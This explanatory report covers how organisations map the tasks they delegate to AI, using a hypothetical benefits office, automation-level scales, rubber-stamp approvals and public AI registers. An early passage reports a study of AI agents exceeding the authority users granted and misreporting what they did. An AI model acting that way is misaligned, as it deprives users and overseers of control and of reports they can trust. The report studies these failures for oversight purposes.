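# Mapping the tasks delegated to AI systems and assessing the effects on human autonomy and oversight

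## What it means to hand a task to an AI system

Organisations have begun to give parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems sort incoming mail, check documents and write replies, and some now carry out long sequences of steps with little human involvement. Researchers studying this delegation try to establish which tasks an organisation has handed over and how the change affects the people who used to do the work, those who now oversee it, and those who live with the results. Their research produces a task map, a record of which tasks the organisation has delegated to AI, to what extent, and which people remain responsible.

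*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of its coding tool, Claude Code. The share of interactions in which users delegated a task to the tool rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. These figures cover one product over eight months, so they are better evidence that delegation is growing than of how common it is.

### A benefits office and its six tasks

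In a hypothetical example, a municipal benefits office receives 2,000 claims a week and uses AI for six tasks. The software sorts claims by type and urgency, checks whether payslips and tenancy agreements support what the claimant wrote, calculates the entitlement, flags suspected fraud, drafts the decision, and writes to claimants to ask for a missing bank statement or tell them the outcome.

The arrangement involves three groups. Caseworkers once did all six tasks by hand and still handle claims, now with the software's output in front of them. Overseers monitor the AI system's work and intervene when it goes wrong; in a small office, an overseer may be a caseworker with an extra duty. Claimants are the affected persons. The office's work is about them and done for them, but they had no say in the arrangement.

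### Tasks, agents and discretion

A task is a piece of work with a goal and a result that someone can check. It is smaller than a job and larger than a single action. In a benefits office, "caseworker" is a job, opening a scanned payslip is an action, and checking whether the papers support the claim is a task. The borders between these categories are partly a matter of choice. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) addresses the same problem in research teams that include AI. It recommends describing the work in enough detail to separate the consequential judgements, while keeping the description usable for comparison. By that standard, the office might have to split "drafting decisions" in two, because restating a claimant's income is clerical, while concluding that two people live as a couple is a consequential judgement.

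Delegating a task to an AI system means having it do all or part of the task and giving it some authority over how. People give it this authority even when they don't intend to, because they write instructions in ordinary language and leave most of the details open. This matters most with AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Suppose a caseworker tells an agent to get the missing papers for a claim. The agent has to decide which papers count as missing, whether to write to the claimant or query another department's database, what deadline to set, and how much to report back. Mittal and colleagues likewise place an agent's discretion in interpreting and planning the task, in acting, and in reporting.

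They also used 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to build a catalogue of 23 kinds of failure there, leaving out cases where an agent merely lacked the ability to do the work. The catalogue covers failures of conduct, such as exceeding the authority a user had granted, misreporting what the agent had done, or consuming time and money without making progress. An office that judges an agent only by whether the papers arrive would miss most of these kinds of failure. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Reddit users choose what to post and may not resemble other users of AI agents, so the catalogue shows the range of failures but not how often they occur. The ratings are also only opinions, since nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures.

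### Who chooses, and who can stop it

Assistance differs from delegation in who chooses the action and who can stop it. A caseworker who asks for a draft letter, edits it and sends it is being assisted. If the software instead picks the claimants, writes the letters and sends them, the office has delegated the task. A caseworker must then step in to stop a letter, whereas a draft goes out only if she sends it.

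*Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside people's online accounts, makes a similar distinction. A browser extension changes how a page looks, but the user still decides on and executes each transaction. With the user's permission, an agent can fill in the forms and coordinate the whole workflow as her proxy.

Software can make a choice while a person keeps the power to stop it. For example, the software may choose the letter but need a caseworker's approval to send it. This is why researchers speak of levels of automation instead of treating it as either on or off. Zheng and colleagues divide authority more finely, into permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect or stop, and a different party can hold each permission. An overseer in the benefits office might see every fraud flag but have no permission to lift one. People who use AI seem to make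 similar distinctions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants judged separately how much work an AI should execute, how closely humans should stay involved, how much leadership the AI should hold, and where authority over consequential decisions should remain.

Asking who chooses can give a misleading answer, though. A caseworker who signs a refusal drafted by software has formally chosen it, but the software may still have shaped the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even when they kept final approval. Zheng and colleagues add that whoever controls which options appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. An office that classes every signed draft as assistance may therefore be mislabelling delegation. To find out, it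 would have to look at how caseworkers treat the drafts.

### What moves along with the work

A manager who delegates hiring to a deputy gives her the right to choose, a duty to choose well and some of the accountability for the choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, applies this idea to AI. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and some mechanism for establishing trust. Splitting a job into pieces and passing them to software is not enough to meet this definition.

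Once software raises the fraud flags, it determines whose claim an investigator will open, so authority over that choice has moved to the software. Responsibility is harder to trace. The caseworker who used to spot an odd payslip had a duty to read it properly. She no longer has that duty, and the program cannot take it on because it cannot answer to an appeals panel. In practice, responsibility falls on the manager who bought the tool, the analyst who set its threshold, or the overseer who should have caught the error. If nobody recorded which of them is responsible, the office will have to settle it during the first serious complaint.

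Tomašev and colleagues expect trouble of this sort in long chains of delegation, where the person at the top cannot reasonably audit the last link and nobody clearly answers for the outcome. An organisation may also add a human to the chain who has authority in name only and is there to absorb the blame, which they call a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Elish. One overseer who had to approve all 2,000 decisions in a 37.5-hour working week would have a little over a minute for each, and would be close to that position even if she had full authority on paper.

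The framework is a proposal, and much of it concerns markets in which AI agents hire one another. The definition is useful outside that setting because the office can use it to check who held authority over a task before and after the change, and whether anyone took up the responsibility. It also covers AI systems delegating work to people, as when software sorts the claims and thereby determines which caseworker gets the difficult ones. Software already assigns work in much the same way in ride-hailing and logistics.

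Human autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own judgements and values and to act on them, though philosophers have several competing theories of it. (Engineers use the same word for a machine's ability to work without direction.) Handing over a task does not automatically reduce a person's autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, includes a scale for the risk that a user's actions, or actions the AI takes for them, do not express the user's own values. The lowest rating covers conversations in which the AI helps a user think but the user keeps full control of the choice, as well as actions the AI takes itself in low-stakes or purely technical matters, such as writing code. By this measure, a caseworker who no longer adds up rent and income by hand has lost very little autonomy, while one who no longer forms her own view of whether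 a claimant is honest has lost a good deal more. The scale covers only the person using the AI, so it does not measure the effect on a claimant whose payments stop without an explanation.

Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor an AI system's work to reduce harm and have the power to intervene. Reading a weekly summary with no power to halt anything does not qualify. Oversight may still be ineffective even when people have that power.

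### Why the task is the unit

If one language model served all six tasks, a list of the office's AI systems would have a single entry and would not show what the office had delegated or how the consequences of an error differ between tasks. A sorting error delays a claim by a few days. A calculation error costs somebody money, but a colleague can redo the sum and the office can pay the difference. A false fraud flag may stop the income of a family that did nothing wrong, and a colleague cannot check it by redoing a sum. Tomašev and colleagues treat these differences as characteristics of the task: criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how difficult and resource-intensive it is to check the result), and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects).

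The opposite case, in which several systems share one task, is just as awkward. One program reads the payslip, another compares the income with tax records, another scores the discrepancy, and a language model writes the summary that reaches the investigator. If the first program misreads a digit, the summary will present the resulting discrepancy in fluent prose. A list of these systems would have four innocuous entries and would omit the task they perform together, which is deciding whom to suspect. Zheng and colleagues address this by starting from the activity, then identifying the actors who perform it and those who may authorise its consequences, because an actor may perform several activities or share one with other actors.

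A list of jobs would be too coarse for mapping delegated tasks, because caseworkers can keep their job title while software takes over much of their work. A log of single actions would be too detailed, because it would record every file the software opened without showing which judgement it was using each file to make.

Some evidence suggests that users also think in terms of tasks. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. When they regretted delegating something, they objected to actions they had not authorised, not to incorrect output. But these students were delegating on their own behalf and could withdraw permission, whereas a claimant lives with a delegation that someone else arranged. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to what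 the office owes her.

### From the control tower to the claims desk

The question of what to leave to people is much older than AI. In 1951 ten psychologists advised the American Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Engineers came to call these eleven statements the Fitts list, and to call the division of work between people and machines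 function allocation.

For the benefits office, the list still suggests a sensible-sounding division of work, in which the machine calculates and a person judges whether a claimant is lying. It has aged badly in other respects. De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* as a good approximation of what gets automated, but they acknowledge that machine learning had already brought inductive reasoning to computers. They also report that Fitts called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. The more damaging objection in their survey comes from Dekker and Woods, who deny that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argue that giving a machine the task it is good at creates new weaknesses in the people around it.

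Fitts and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They thought that people make poor monitors, because long inactivity makes them inattentive and because nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing what the traffic looked like just before it. They suggested that machines should monitor people on matters of safety. They also expected pilots who rely on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. Part of this was informed opinion, and they asked for research to test the claim about monitoring.

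*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) develops such worries into a full argument, with examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have lost them. It also tends to happen when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than average. Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the organisation installed the machine because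 human judgement was not good enough, it has no obvious grounds for asking a human to judge the machine's decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because it so rarely needs a person to step in.

Only some of this applies to a claims desk. Losing touch with the current state of the process matters less there, because a doubtful claim can wait until morning and the caseworker can read the file from the beginning, whereas a reactor fault may leave only seconds to respond. The point about skill applies almost unchanged. If software settles the plain claims, caseworkers are left with the irregular incomes, disputed households and contradictory papers, and new recruits never work through the hundreds of ordinary cases from which their older colleagues learned to recognise an odd one. Bainbridge described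 the first operators of automated plants as relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have. Tomašev and colleagues foresee the same for people who work with AI agents. This prediction is based on how skills form, and only measurement in offices that use AI can confirm it.

Before anyone had built the system, Fitts and colleagues asked what people and machines should do. An organisation that already uses AI for six tasks has to ask this afterwards as well, and comparing the abilities of people and machines will not be enough. It should use its task map to answer three questions. Which tasks, and which parts of them, did the office hand over, and with how much authority? How has this affected the caseworkers' judgement and skill, the overseers' ability to step in, and the claimants? Given those answers, what should the office allow the software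 to do?

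## How far a task is delegated

A task map needs a value for the degree of delegation, meaning how much of a task, and at which stage, the AI system carries out without a human decision. Without that value, the entry "AI drafts the decisions" could describe an office where software suggests wording or one where it sends out refusals overnight. Researchers have proposed many scales for the degree of delegation, but these measure different things, so an office that mixes them will not be able to compare the values it records.

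### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the levels and applies each to an invented case, a letter asking a claimant for a missing bank statement.

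| Level | What the computer does | The letter to the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A caseworker notices the gap, writes the letter and sends it |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | Software lists all the letters the office could send |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Software shows the three most suitable letters |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software proposes a letter, which the caseworker may send herself |
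| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Software sends the letter once she clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Software sends the letter at ten o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Software sends the letter and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | She can find the letter in a log if she looks |
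| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform a person | Software notifies her only of letters that it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Software sends the letter, and she has no part in it |

The steps between levels differ in kind as well as in size. From level 2 to level 4, the software narrows the caseworker's options. Between levels 5 and 6 the default changes, so that a letter she ignores is sent. From level 7 to level 9 the software sends the letter regardless, and the levels differ only in how much she learns about it. Moving from 6 to 7 removes her power to stop a letter, while moving from 7 to 8 removes a notification, so averaging the levels of an office's six tasks would give a meaningless number.

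Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) quotes Sheridan as saying in 2000 that he was surprised how seriously people had taken the published descriptions.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task the software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, one system may gather and analyse all the information but leave the choice to a person, while another only carries out the action a person has chosen.

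Crowston and Bolici (2019), in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, applied the four stages to office tasks such as computer help desk work. If users report their problems by email, a system supports the first and last stages, but a person still makes the diagnosis and chooses the remedy, so nothing has been automated yet. They also describe a step where a choice is easy to miss. A machine-learning system typically produces a score, which becomes a decision once it is compared with a threshold. An investigator who reads fraud scores and uses them to pick claims makes the choice herself, whereas software that flags every claim above a cut-off makes it using a number that a manager may have set once and forgotten.

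The wording of the ten levels suits choices and actions better than it suits steps such as reading a payslip. The classification below therefore rates each stage more coarsely, as "full", "part" or "none", and adds the ten-level number for the task as a whole. Crowston and Bolici similarly ask only whether software does a step partly or fully. "Full" means the software completes the stage without a human decision, "part" means a person contributes to it or must approve the result, and "none" means a person does it. Approval belongs to the choice stage, so if a letter is sent automatically after a caseworker approves it, the choice is rated "part" and the action "full". The arrangement is hypothetical.

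| Task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims | full | full | full | full | 7 |
| Checking documents | full | full | part | none | 4 |
| Calculating entitlement | part | full | part | full | 5 |
| Flagging suspected fraud | full | full | full | full | 7 for flagged claims, 8 for the rest |
| Drafting decisions | full | full | part | full | 5 |
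| Writing to claimants | full | full | full | full | 6 |

Calculating entitlement and drafting decisions are both at level 5 because a caseworker approves the result of each. For the calculation, she has asked the claimant about irregular earnings and typed in the answers, so she may notice if the total leaves out those earnings. For the draft, she sees only information that the software has processed. If it misread the tenancy agreement, she will approve a conclusion based on that mistake, and nothing on her screen will reveal it. The stage entries show this difference between the tasks, but the level alone does not.

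The stages also don't show whether a caseworker can object beforehand. Sorting, flagging and writing have identical entries in all four columns, but the caseworker has that chance only with the letters. A useful entry in the task map therefore gives both the stage and the level.

### Independence, need and role

The ten levels measure how independently a machine works. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much human involvement a task needs. At H1 the AI agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input to do its best work. At H3 the agent and the person are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

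Higher numbers mean more human involvement, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and a higher number is not better. Shao and colleagues consider tasks at H1 and H2 suitable for automation, and those at H3 to H5 suitable for augmentation, in which AI supports a person's work. They describe the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars as "AI-first", in contrast to their own scale.

People can disagree about how much collaboration with an AI system a task requires. Shao and colleagues asked workers to judge this, and asked AI experts what level of collaboration was feasible with current technology. The experts' agreement on the feasible level was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The feasible level can also change when a better model comes out, even if an office still delegates the same work.

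Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user. To isolate the role, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that receives the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- **Operator (L1):** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
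- **Collaborator (L2):** The user edits the agent's plan, divides the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time.
- **Consultant (L3):** The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over.
- **Approver (L4):** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
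- **Observer (L5):** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Because only the role changes, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can give even a highly capable agent a low level of autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may keep asking for feedback. In the benefits office, a calculator and an agent with access to the payment system could have the same level of autonomy, but the agent could do far more damage.

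For drafting decisions, the office might record level 5 on the ten-level scale, "approver" on Feng's, and H4 if its caseworkers believe that a sound refusal needs their input. These entries are compatible because the level and the role describe how the office has arranged the work, while the H-rating is an opinion about what the work requires. If caseworkers rate a task H4 and the office runs it at level 7, the arrangement is worth reviewing.

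Labels can also mislead because different scales use the same word differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the "consultant" is an AI used only when a person calls on it, and Feng's, in which the consultant is the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's agents by risk, adopts Feng's roles but describes the observer as able only to monitor and does not mention the off-switch. An office that uses the label "observer" in its map should therefore record whether that person can intervene.

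### Cases that strain the scales

Suppose the software drafts 400 letters overnight and sends them at ten in the morning unless a caseworker objects. (The figures in this and the following examples are invented.) This is level 6, but it doesn't clearly fit any of Feng's roles. An approver must agree to a consequential action before the software takes it, and an observer can only switch everything off, whereas this caseworker can stop a single letter.

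She also needs time to use her veto. If she starts at eight and needs two minutes for each letter, she can read 60 before ten o'clock, and the other 340 go out as they would at level 7. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which trading algorithms could destabilise a market before anyone had time to react, leaving the traders' authority meaningless. A level-6 entry is hard to interpret without knowing how long the delay is and how many items pass through it.

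Fraud-flagging software selects which claims are investigated, although an investigator decides every case she opens. If the software flags 60 of the week's 2,000 claims, it has also decided that the other 1,940 need no investigation, and nobody reviews that decision. Selecting claims therefore needs its own row in the map, because a map that covered only the investigations would show a human decision in every case. In the invented arrangement, the unflagged claims are at level 8, because staff see their scores only if they ask.

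Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which also makes their roles awkward to apply here. In this office, the user might be the manager who scheduled the nightly fraud check. The investigator receives the results without requesting them, so she is not the user, even though her work depends on them more than the manager's does. None of these scales includes a role for the claimant.

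### Permitted and practised delegation

A recommendation that people almost always accept is harder to classify. Suppose caseworkers sign 1,980 of the week's 2,000 drafted decisions without changing a word. Under the office's rules this is level 5, because no decision goes out without approval. If the caseworkers read the files and the drafts are good, level 5 also describes what happens in practice. If they sign without reading, the arrangement works much like level 7, except that someone has to click to approve each decision. The acceptance rate is 99% in both cases, so the office cannot use it to determine whether caseworkers are reading the files.

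Permitted delegation is what the rules and settings allow an AI system to do without a human decision. Practised delegation is what the system actually does without one. A signature counts as a human decision only if the person considered the matter. Practised delegation can exceed permitted delegation, as when caseworkers sign drafts without reading them. It can also fall short, as when a caseworker who distrusts the calculator redoes every sum by hand even though the office no longer requires it.

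Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for agents whose users are approvers, and they point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky poses a similar risk to one that needs none. Zheng and colleagues consider an approval substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. An office can check its screens and procedures to find out whether its caseworkers have these powers, but not whether they use them.

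Permitted delegation is the easier half to document. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. They also sketch a test for assigning the level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a helper approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and becomes more involved with each round until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level is the one that matches the least help it needed.

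This procedure is slightly at odds with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since a more capable agent will tend to need less help and so score higher on autonomy. Neither the certificate nor the test would show how carefully a caseworker reviews the fortieth draft of the afternoon.

For that, the office needs records of what people do, and these are easy to misread. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, randomly assigned people to three versions of a mock exam registration website. In the first, users made the selections themselves. In the second, the system suggested a solution that they could edit. In the third, the system made the choice, and users could accept it, reject it or ask for another. Among the 160 people who started the task, the proportion who intervened at all did not differ significantly between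 the versions. People made fewer interventions in the two versions with system support, where they overrode or rejected the system's choices instead of editing the fields directly.

The drop is hard to interpret because the study counted edits as interventions even when users were doing the whole task themselves. Qasemzadeh also warns that a low count may mean users were satisfied with the output or had little opportunity to change it. A log showing that caseworkers stopped only three letters last month would be ambiguous in the same way.

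Experience in more complex settings gives a similar reason for caution. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with Kaber, another human factors researcher, agree with him that the models of stages and levels may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions can differ from what researchers observe. An office should therefore check whether the level of delegation in its rules matches what happens in practice. The time caseworkers spend on each draft, the documents they open, the changes they make and the drafts they reject are all relevant evidence. None of it is conclusive, since a caseworker can open a payslip without reading it.

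### Whether control has to fall as automation rises

On each of these scales, human involvement falls as the machine's independence rises. Shneiderman objects that this encourages designers to believe they must give up human control to gain automation. He cites a 2012 US Defense Science Board report, which found it unproductive to plan development around levels of autonomy. He instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

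Shneiderman illustrates this with four ways of giving pain relief to a hospital patient. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated device sets the dose from sensor data, but the patient has hardly any say and the sensors cannot assess the pain she feels. A basic pump lets her squeeze a trigger for more medicine, then locks for 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose. The design he favours keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and explains the limits to the patient. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these pumps.

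Automation and human control need not both be high for every task. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. But Shneiderman warns against excess in either direction. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic flight-control system that the manual did not describe and pilots were not trained to override. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls the two errors over-automation and over-control.

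Some of Shneiderman's examples are less of a problem for the older models than he suggests. A phone camera sets the focus while the photographer decides what to photograph, so one part of the work is highly automated and another is not. The model by Parasuraman and colleagues can describe this because it gives each stage its own level of automation. They present the model as a way to decide which functions to automate and to what extent, although Shneiderman reads their underlying message as a push towards full automation.

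His argument is stronger where a person controls the automated function itself. For example, a photographer can touch the screen to correct the focus while the automation still does the focusing. A single automation level does not capture this control. Two benefits offices might both sort claims at level 7, with software that assigns each claim to a queue and then notifies a caseworker, but give the caseworker different amounts of control. In one office she can see why a claim went to the slow queue, move it, and suspend the sorting if a whole batch looks wrong, while in the other she can only work through the queue she has been given.

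The comparison with consumer devices has limits, though. A photographer sees at once that her own picture is blurred, but a caseworker who approves a mistaken refusal may never find out. The claimant knows the refusal is mistaken but has no control over the software. Shneiderman says that researchers have yet to develop objective measures of control and autonomy, so whether a design offers "high control" is still the designer's opinion. Alongside the level of each task, an office can still record whether caseworkers can see the grounds for a result, change it, and halt the process, and when someone last did each of these.

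## Registers, inventories and permission lists

Governments that publish registers of their AI systems mostly compile them from the top down. An official asks the people who run each process what they have handed to software, checks the answers against documents, and writes an entry. An organisation can build its task map the same way.

### Interviews, steps and documents

In the benefits office, the work would begin with an interview with the process owner, the manager responsible for claims from arrival to payment. She would probably say that software drafts decisions and caseworkers make them. That is the official arrangement, but it isn't detailed enough to record a degree of delegation. The interviewer would therefore go through one ordinary claim with her step by step, asking who decides which people belong to the household, and who picks the legal ground for a refusal, writes the reasons,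 approves the text and issues it. At each step he would also ask what happens if nobody responds, because a default can then take effect without anyone making a decision.

He can check her account against documents. Contracts and invoices show which products the office pays for, including modules she forgot to mention. Access records show which files each program's account can open and which it can change. If the drafting module can place a letter in the outgoing post, decisions go out without a person sending them, and a manager who thinks of the software as a writing aid may not know this. Finally, the office names an owner for each entry, who must keep it accurate.

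The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for its scheme of public records on algorithms, sets out much the same procedure. A single point of contact in each central department covered by the scheme maps the tools in use. A lead for each record then collects details through workshops, meetings or a circulated form, and gets the rest from suppliers and existing impact assessments. The record also names a senior responsible owner, who should ideally be accountable for both the tool's technical delivery and how staff use it. Once they have the information, most teams need three to five hours to write a record, which comes to between 18 and 30 hours for the benefits office's six tasks.

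Interviews tend to miss informal uses of AI. A process owner can describe the process she set up, but she may not know that a caseworker pastes awkward claims into a chatbot. Finding that kind of use takes logs and surveys.

### What four public schemes record

US federal agencies list their AI "use cases" under memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public, which is close to a task. The form has fields for the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits, outputs, supplier, data and stage of development, but none for what the AI may do without a human decision.

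For deployed uses that an agency classifies as high-impact, the form also covers testing, potential impacts, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. Most of the questions on these topics are multiple-choice, so an agency can confirm that claimants have an appeal process without describing it.

British records start from the tool but cover more of the process around it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last revised in May 2025, separates a short summary for the general public from eight more detailed sheets. The records have fields for how the tool fits into a decision, what information it gives staff, which decisions people make or review, how often staff use it, and how an affected person can appeal. The guidance illustrates these with a fictional council whose software allocates about 3,000 school places a year.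 Officers check the allocation and can override it, a director approves it, and the council tracks how many allocations people override and how many appeals succeed. A reader could work out the degree of delegation from that record, but only because the fictional council reported so much. Teams choose their own performance measures, so a real council could leave out the overrides.

The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, has a similar design. Organisations describe the goal and impact of an algorithm, the considerations behind its use, human intervention, risk management, the legal basis and any impact assessments.

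The EU database for high-risk systems is organised around products. Annex VIII of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to register a system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and its market status, among other details. A public authority that uses the system adds its own entry, which links to the provider's and summarises the authority's impact assessments. Two municipalities might buy the same program to draft decisions, but one has a caseworker approve each decision while the other sends them out without review. Both entries would link to the same product description, and neither would have a field for recording this difference.

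| Scheme | The task | Degree of delegation | Human role | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventories | Yes, as a use case | No | Operator training, for deployed high-impact uses | Expected benefits; impacts and appeals for deployed high-impact uses |
| UK standard | Through the tool's scope and place in the process | Only in free text | Yes | Risks, impact assessments and appeals |
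| Dutch register | Through the algorithm's goal | Only in free text | Yes | Goal and impact; impact assessments |
| EU database | Through the product's intended purpose | No | No separate field | Summaries of public authorities' impact assessments |

The US form has no field for the degree of delegation, but an agency's view of how much it has delegated can determine how much it reports. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. OMB lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial AI collectively, including generating first drafts of documents, unless the use is high-impact. (The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated ones.) An agency that used commercial software to draft benefit refusals might reason that the caseworker's approval was the real basis for each decision.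 It could then report the drafting in a single line that also covered briefings and memos. The inventory would not show whether caseworkers had read the drafts before approving them.

US federal agencies listed 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, said that many agencies justified this by denying that the AI was the principal basis for decisions. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

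### How complete the registers are

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the US inventory for 2025 at 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop reports a rise of nearly 70%, evidently from a different baseline, since the 2024 total eventually reached 2,133, according to its article *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

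Both percentages reflect changes in reporting as well as growth in AI use. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began including research it had previously left out. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 participating agencies in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. The total number of uses leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and about 9% of the entries describe uses agencies had already retired.

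GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed an earlier round of inventories from 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. The 2025 edition also has gaps. Some agencies did not maintain the identifiers that let a reader follow a use from one year to the next, and Friedler found less detail on risk management at the Department of Veterans Affairs than in 2024. In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. Around that time, several agencies changed their inventories, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. The inventory alone does not show whether an agency removed the label to correct a mistake or to avoid a duty.

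The British scheme started slowly. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reported that it held seven records in March 2024, and that only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied. By January 2025 it held 33 records, ten of them from local authorities that had volunteered. That March, the Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that too few departments were being open about their algorithm-assisted decisions, and asked for a progress report in six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

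The total had risen to 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Departments had also met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but departments measured themselves against their own lists, and the commitment did not cover their associated public bodies.

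In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the technology department kept a register of AI systems across government. The minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). But the standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. A municipal benefits office would not have to use it, since the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends it for the wider public sector.

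The Dutch register also had large gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit identified 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5% of them in the register. Nobody can yet check the EU database this way, because the duty to register high-risk systems does not yet apply.

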